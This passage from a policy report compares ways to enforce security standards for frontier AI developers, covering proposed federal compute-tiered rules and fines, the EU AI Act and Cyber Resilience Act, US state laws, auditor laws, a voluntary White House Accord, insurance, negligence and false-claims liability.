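For the government standards, Congress would give an institute in the Department of Commerce the power to write and enforce requirements. The institute would sort developers by the number of calculations used to train their models. Developers above 10²⁶ would need a plan for keeping out foreign states and would undergo regular audits and simulated attacks by government teams. Those between 10²³ and 10²⁶ would follow a baseline and have an audit every year. Those below 10²³ would register their models and certify themselves.

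The number of calculations used to train a model is fairly easy to check, but it is only a rough guide to the model's danger. A company that copied a frontier model by training on its answers might need much less computing power than the original developer did.

Fines would start at $100,000 for faults such as late incident reports. A systemic failure would cost at least $10 million, plus perhaps $5 million for each day the developer left it unfixed. To protect smaller companies, Mitch and colleagues would cap the total at a share of annual revenue, such as 2%. For a company with $500 million in revenue, that cap is $10 million, so the daily fines would add nothing. A company with $20 billion in revenue would reach its $400 million cap after 78 days. The institute could also stop the company from training or deploying models, which might worry a frontier developer more than the fine.

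Authorisation for federal use would be easier to introduce because agencies already set conditions for their suppliers. The requirements would depend on the data, so a model for human-resources work might need only RAND's SL1 to SL3, while one that analyses Top Secret material would need SL5. However, a developer that found the requirements too expensive could decline the contract and keep training the same model for other customers.

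An industry group would know more about frontier data centres than most regulators, and developers might take rules more seriously if they had helped write them. But developers could leave the group if its rules became too demanding, so it would be under pressure to keep them weak. It could still develop useful standards that a regulator later adopted, as happened in the electricity industry.

Under the last option, the government would share intelligence about attackers, test developers' defences and help vet their staff. Developers cannot easily get this help elsewhere, so it would be worth providing under any of the options. With this help alone, though, a developer could still refuse the upgrade in the earlier example.

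### How general software standards gained legal force

The SSDF gained force in the United States through government purchasing. In May 2021, President Biden ordered agencies to buy more secure software. In September 2022, the White House budget office told agencies to collect signed statements from software producers, and the White House approved a common form in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*.

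This force was easy to remove. The Trump administration had already dropped a plan to write the form into federal purchasing rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). In January 2026, less than two years after the White House approved the form, Vought made it optional in a four-paragraph memorandum. Morrison Foerster expects the change to create more uncertainty for sellers, since agencies may now ask for different things (*OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements*, 2026).

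Vought also objected that the old policy neglected threats from insecure hardware. This is a fair criticism, especially for AI data centres, but it is a better reason to add hardware to the form than to abandon a common form. The withdrawal also affects RAND's second option, which Mitch and colleagues planned to build on the 2022 memorandum. The government would now have to issue a new policy.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is much harder to undo because it is legislation. It covers "products with digital elements", from baby monitors to operating systems. Manufacturers must design them securely, fix flaws and give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability. The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

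Harmonised standards will supply much of the technical detail. Most manufacturers may assess their own products, but some riskier products need an outside assessment. National authorities can order a product off the market. Companies that breach the main security duties face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Cyber Resilience Act will do less for frontier models than its breadth suggests. It covers products that companies sell in the EU, so it may cover an app or device with a model inside. It mostly doesn't cover services that customers reach only through a website, or clusters that train models for a company's own use. It could improve the security of equipment that developers buy, such as network switches, but it does not require developers to protect their model weights.

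### Current AI laws and the White House Accord

The table compares the main laws for frontier developers with two California laws on auditors and the voluntary White House Accord.

| Measure | Who is covered | What they have to meet | Who checks or enforces | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for systemic risk | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | The Act's own duties, with the Code as one way to show compliance | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
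| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties for those above $500 million in revenue | The law's reporting duties and the developer's own framework | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Similar to California | A state oversight office and the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, with most duties for those above $500 million in revenue | Similar to California, plus a yearly audit | Independent auditors and the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
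| California SB 813 | Auditors that apply for state designation | Criteria that the state will publish | Government Operations Agency | Loss of designation |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors that check compliance with state law | Rules on registration, reports and independence | Government Operations Agency | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General |
| White House Accord | Six companies | Four layers of oversight, with no common test | Staff, outside evaluators and company boards | None |

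The EU has the strongest powers. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, a tenth of the threshold in American state laws. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and require a developer to add safeguards or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer that breaks the Act, refuses access or supplies misleading information.

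Signing the Code of Practice can affect the size of a fine, because the Commission must take the developer's commitments into account when it sets one. A developer that doesn't sign has to show that its own methods are adequate. The Commission can fine a signatory only for breaching the Act, not merely for breaking the Code. But a signatory that ignores the Code's security measures would have trouble showing that it had met the Act's cybersecurity duty some other way.

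California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to an official summary reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the framework must describe how the developer approaches national standards, international standards and industry best practices. SB 53 doesn't choose a standard. A developer that commits to RAND's SL3 in its framework must meet it, but another developer can commit to less.

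This gives developers a reason to be vague. A company that promises that two people will approve every transfer of weights can break the law by letting one person do it, but it is much harder to show that a company broke a promise to use "appropriate controls." SB 53 limits the problem by listing subjects that the framework must cover, including the security of unreleased weights, but a developer can address all of them without committing to much.

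New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments that brought it close to California's law. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, but its framework and audit requirements do not begin until 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Developers in Illinois must report critical safety incidents to the state emergency agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026).

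Illinois's yearly audit is the biggest difference between the states. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* finds nothing like it in California or New York. An attorney general's office does not normally employ people who can inspect a training cluster, so without an auditor it would depend largely on company reports, journalists and whistleblowers. But the auditor only checks compliance with the law, which lets developers set most of their own targets, so a weak framework could pass every year.

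Lawyers disagree about how well the state laws fit together. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them a de facto national standard, because developers will offer the same models in all three states. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe an "emerging patchwork" in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Davis Wright Tremaine's view seems more accurate on the main duties, since one careful framework could probably satisfy all three laws. The patchwork could become a bigger problem if other states add their own audit rules, or a federal law could replace all the state laws.

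California's two newer laws, both signed in September 2026, regulate auditors. SB 813 gives the state until 2028 to set up a system for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise. These auditors may accept market-rate payment from the companies they examine, but not payment that depends on the result, and no developer has to hire one. AB 1405 is stricter, because from 2029 it bars unregistered auditors from selling audits of compliance with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Neither law requires developers to have a yearly audit, but together they could help customers and courts recognise a competent auditor.

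The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers some of the same ground without penalties. On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to four layers of oversight:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and keeps them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks whether those controls work and has any faults fixed.
3. An independent outside evaluator checks the controls as well.
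4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees repairs.

The Accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet to develop standards, which governments could later write into law. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms partly as "police yourselves". That fairly describes the enforcement, although the promise of outside evaluation goes further than California law requires.

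The federal government has also tried to review models before their release. A June 2026 executive order set a 30-day review period, down from 90 days in a leaked draft. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* quotes an adviser who attributed a delay in signing to industry pushback. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the final order, according to Fortune (2026). This suggests that developers may support government oversight in general but resist its most demanding terms.

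In the earlier example, a developer needed to face a fine of more than $440 million to justify the upgrade. If it had $20 billion in revenue, the EU could fine it up to 3% of that, or $600 million. The highest state fine for one violation is $3 million, so state laws would have to rely much more on repeated violations and bad publicity. State laws also wouldn't require the upgrade unless the developer's own framework did.

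### Procurement, contracts, insurance and negligence

Even without a regulator, a voluntary standard can have legal consequences if a government or private customer writes it into a contract. The customer can then sue, demand repairs or leave if the developer violates the standard. Such contracts work best when the customer is important to the developer. They work less well when violations would mainly harm people outside the contract, who usually cannot enforce it.

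Insurers can ask for certain safeguards before they sell a policy, and charge more to companies that lack them. This gives a developer a reason to improve its safeguards before anything goes wrong. But a policy pays only up to a limit. If an insurer's largest possible payment is $100 million, it has little reason to worry about the difference between a $1 billion disaster and a $100 billion one. Insurers also have little experience with the theft of frontier models on which to base their prices.

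Negligence law lets victims seek compensation from a company that failed to take reasonable care, and a standard can help a court decide what was reasonable. For instance, if a standard calls for encrypting model weights and most developers do so, a victim could cite it as evidence against a developer that didn't. A developer that followed the standard could cite it in its defence, but this would not settle the case, because a court can find that common practice falls short of reasonable care. In 1932, an American court held a tugboat company responsible for lacking working radios even though few tugs carried them.

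California's SB 813 takes a similar approach. In the text GovBuddy reproduces, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, and a developer isn't liable just because it failed to meet a standard identified under the law. If a developer passed an audit of its chatbot and thieves then stole weights from its training cluster, the developer could show the court the audit, and the victims could answer that the auditor never looked at the cluster.

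Lawsuits are a poor substitute for inspections when the harm could be very large. Victims would have to prove that the attacker used a model stolen from the company, that the theft resulted from poor security, and that the company owed them a duty to prevent it. Even if they won, the company might not have enough money to pay them all.

### Breaking a standard and lying about it

Laws against fraud and deception already apply to statements about voluntary standards. A developer that falsely tells a customer it encrypts its model weights can therefore be punished even if no rule requires encryption. Without such a claim, leaving the weights unencrypted might still breach a standard, but punishing the developer for it would require a rule that makes encryption compulsory.

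The American False Claims Act can be a powerful tool for enforcing standards. The government can recover up to three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes false claims for payment, and a whistleblower who brings the case can receive a share. In 2025, Illumina, which makes genetic sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle claims that it had misrepresented its products' cybersecurity to federal agencies. The Justice Department alleged that the company had falsely claimed to follow ISO and NIST standards, and did not have to show that anyone had broken into the machines. Illumina denied the allegations.

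Insurers can also act on false statements. In 2022, Travelers asked a court to cancel a manufacturer's cyber policy because the company had overstated its use of multifactor authentication, and the manufacturer agreed to the cancellation. It lost its cover because of the misstatement, even though using less authentication had not broken any law.

Punishing false claims is attractive while AI standards are still changing, because a court can compare what a company claimed with what it did, without deciding how much security is enough. But a company can stay silent or make its claims too vague to disprove. The SSDF form prevented silence by requiring producers to make a statement. Vought made the form optional, which reduced the number of statements that prosecutors could test.

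SB 53 combines both methods. A large developer in California must follow its own framework, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it does. A company that fails to run a promised test could therefore face one penalty for that failure and another for claiming that it ran the test. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

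Legislators could make vague claims less useful by specifying what developers have to report. A developer might have to state how many copies of its weights exist, how many people can reach them and which RAND level it believes it meets. It could still choose its own level of security, but an auditor could check each answer and customers could compare developers.
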